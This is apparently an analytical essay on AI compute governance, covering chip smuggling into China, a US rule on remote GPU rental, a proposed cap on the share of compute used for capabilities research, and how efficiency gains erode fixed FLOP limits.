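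A shortage of chips also gives labs a reason to use them more efficiently, and DeepSeek's training methods are the best-known result. It is unknown how much of that efficiency the export limits caused, because any lab benefits from cheaper training. DeepSeek published its main methods, so American labs with far more chips can use them too.

Export limits on China don't take chips away from American labs and may even give them more, because when supply is short, Nvidia can sell American customers the chips it can't sell to China. The limits therefore slow followers in China but may slightly speed up progress at the frontier.

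### How many chips get through

The most careful public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the likely sales of each.

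The export-side figure depends mostly on the share of smuggling that anyone detects. Suppose half of the 280,000 really reached China. The total would be 1.4 million if those cases were 10% of all smuggling, 560,000 if they were 25%, and 175,000 if they were 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. One is an American indictment over servers made by Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, where Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find about 50,000 of 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Epoch AI's list doesn't include a report, described by Grunewald, of about 240,000 banned chips moving into China through intermediaries. Some of these may have been Megaspeed's.

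Trade statistics also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers but far too high for ordinary ones. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, but this figure comes from a private database that the firm sells.

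Even with smuggling, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Efficiency gains of 3× a year would make up for a ninefold shortage in two years, and gains of 10× a year would do so in just under one. Yet Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best public closed models. Followers can also distil other models and copy published methods. And because several American labs share the American total, the shortage facing any one Chinese lab may be less than ninefold.

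### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could generally rent one in another country, as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's parent company was Chinese. Megaspeed, for example, bought Nvidia servers for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

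The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

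Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is far smaller than a frontier cluster but still useful. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours, which 760 similar chips could supply in about five months.

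The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a lab might stay below it by renting several hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. The lab couldn't easily train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run separate experiments or teams of agents. So the rule would probably restrict large training runs the most.

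Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Data centres have to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that existing policies can't work without such identity checks. Ownership can be hard to trace. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents them to Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. Operators may also have to check what customers are doing, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site shows.

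Another gap is that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. According to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), a bill on remote access has passed the House of Representatives, but it is not yet law.

The rule has been in force only since 19 November, and the evidence so far is about its effects on business. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. It also reports that Chinese labs may move training to China and keep inference overseas. If so, they will need more chips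 at home, and smuggling will become more profitable.

### A cap on research's share of compute

None of these rules restricts what an American lab does with its own chips, but Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 would. A company would log every job on its chips and convert the hours on different chips to a common unit. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities. The company would publish the share of compute each category uses, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. Finally, the company would move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Dean and Larsen give this example of the shares before and after the move.

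| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable arrangement.

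A simpler calculation shows what such a delay depends on. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% leaves a lab with 23% of its research compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives compute a weight of 0.45, research would slow to about half its pace (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.51) if labour stayed the same. But because the cap is a share of the lab's total compute, the permitted amount grows with that total. If the total triples every year, the lab regains its old research compute in about 16 months, and research that would have taken two years takes just under three. This is close to Dean and Larsen's figure. If the explosion were otherwise one year away, the delay would be about eight months. It would be longer if AI agents did much of the research, because the cap would reduce labour as well as experiments.

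A share cap also gives a company a reason to buy more chips. The company earns money from the compute it moves to customers and can spend that money on a larger cluster. If the new cluster is large enough, 15% of it provides more compute than 66% of the old one.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes. A company could do research on outside compute that its logs don't cover, or it could classify capabilities work as something else. Either could happen without deliberate lying, since staff under a cap have an incentive to decide doubtful cases in their own favour. To discourage misclassification, each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 6% of that compute were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of it 84% of the time (1 − 0.94³⁰). If only 1%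 were, the chance would be 26%. Even when the sample included such a project, someone would have to recognise it as capabilities work from its description.

Dean and Larsen want these reports to carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial disclosures. Other versions of the idea differ in when the shift begins and how a regulator sets it. The Institute for Progress would encourage companies to move compute only after automated research passes a threshold for severe risk. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a minimum share of compute for serving customers, which would be simpler to check because nobody would have to distinguish between kinds of research. The strictest version is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute for inference.

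### How efficiency erodes a fixed limit

A limit can also apply to the size of a training run. Suppose a government bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers keep finding better methods and data, so the largest legal run produces a stronger model each year. After t years of efficiency growth at a rate g, it matches what would have taken

10²⁶ × gᵗ

FLOP when the limit began. The last column below shows how many H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, a developer would need to reach the original capability in 90 days.

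| Years since the limit began | Equivalent run at 3× a year | Equivalent run at 10× a year | H100s for the original capability, at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 11,000 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 1,200 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the government would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years to keep it at the same capability level. Each cut would cover more developers and smaller clusters, which are harder to find. The rental threshold has the same problem, because after about three and a half years at this rate, 760 H100s could do in 90 days what 32,000 can do in that time today.

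According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a limit at that level would not have stopped them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as enforcing FLOP thresholds for training.

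The table may exaggerate the erosion, because it assumes that efficiency would grow just as fast under the limit. Some of the past growth came from methods that save more compute in larger runs. Forethought's totals for 2017 to 2025 imply that efficiency grew about 3.5× a year with rising compute, but would have grown about 1.9× a year with compute held fixed. At the lower rate, a capped run would gain about 3.5-fold in two years instead of 12-fold. But this calculation relies heavily on the switch to the Transformer, and gains from better data or reinforcement learning tasks may depend less on scale.

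Labs also need compute to discover better methods. A limit on the size of each run still allows a hundred experiments at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it slows discovery only where small experiments give misleading results. A limit on total compute also reduces the number of experiments. Parrack notes that more compute also means more AI systems doing research, so a limit on total compute would restrict the workforce as research becomes automated. This limit would still weaken over time, because each efficiency gain lets the same chips run more of these systems, but it would weaken more slowly than a limit on single runs.

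Governments would have to hold down total compute while the industry expands quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.
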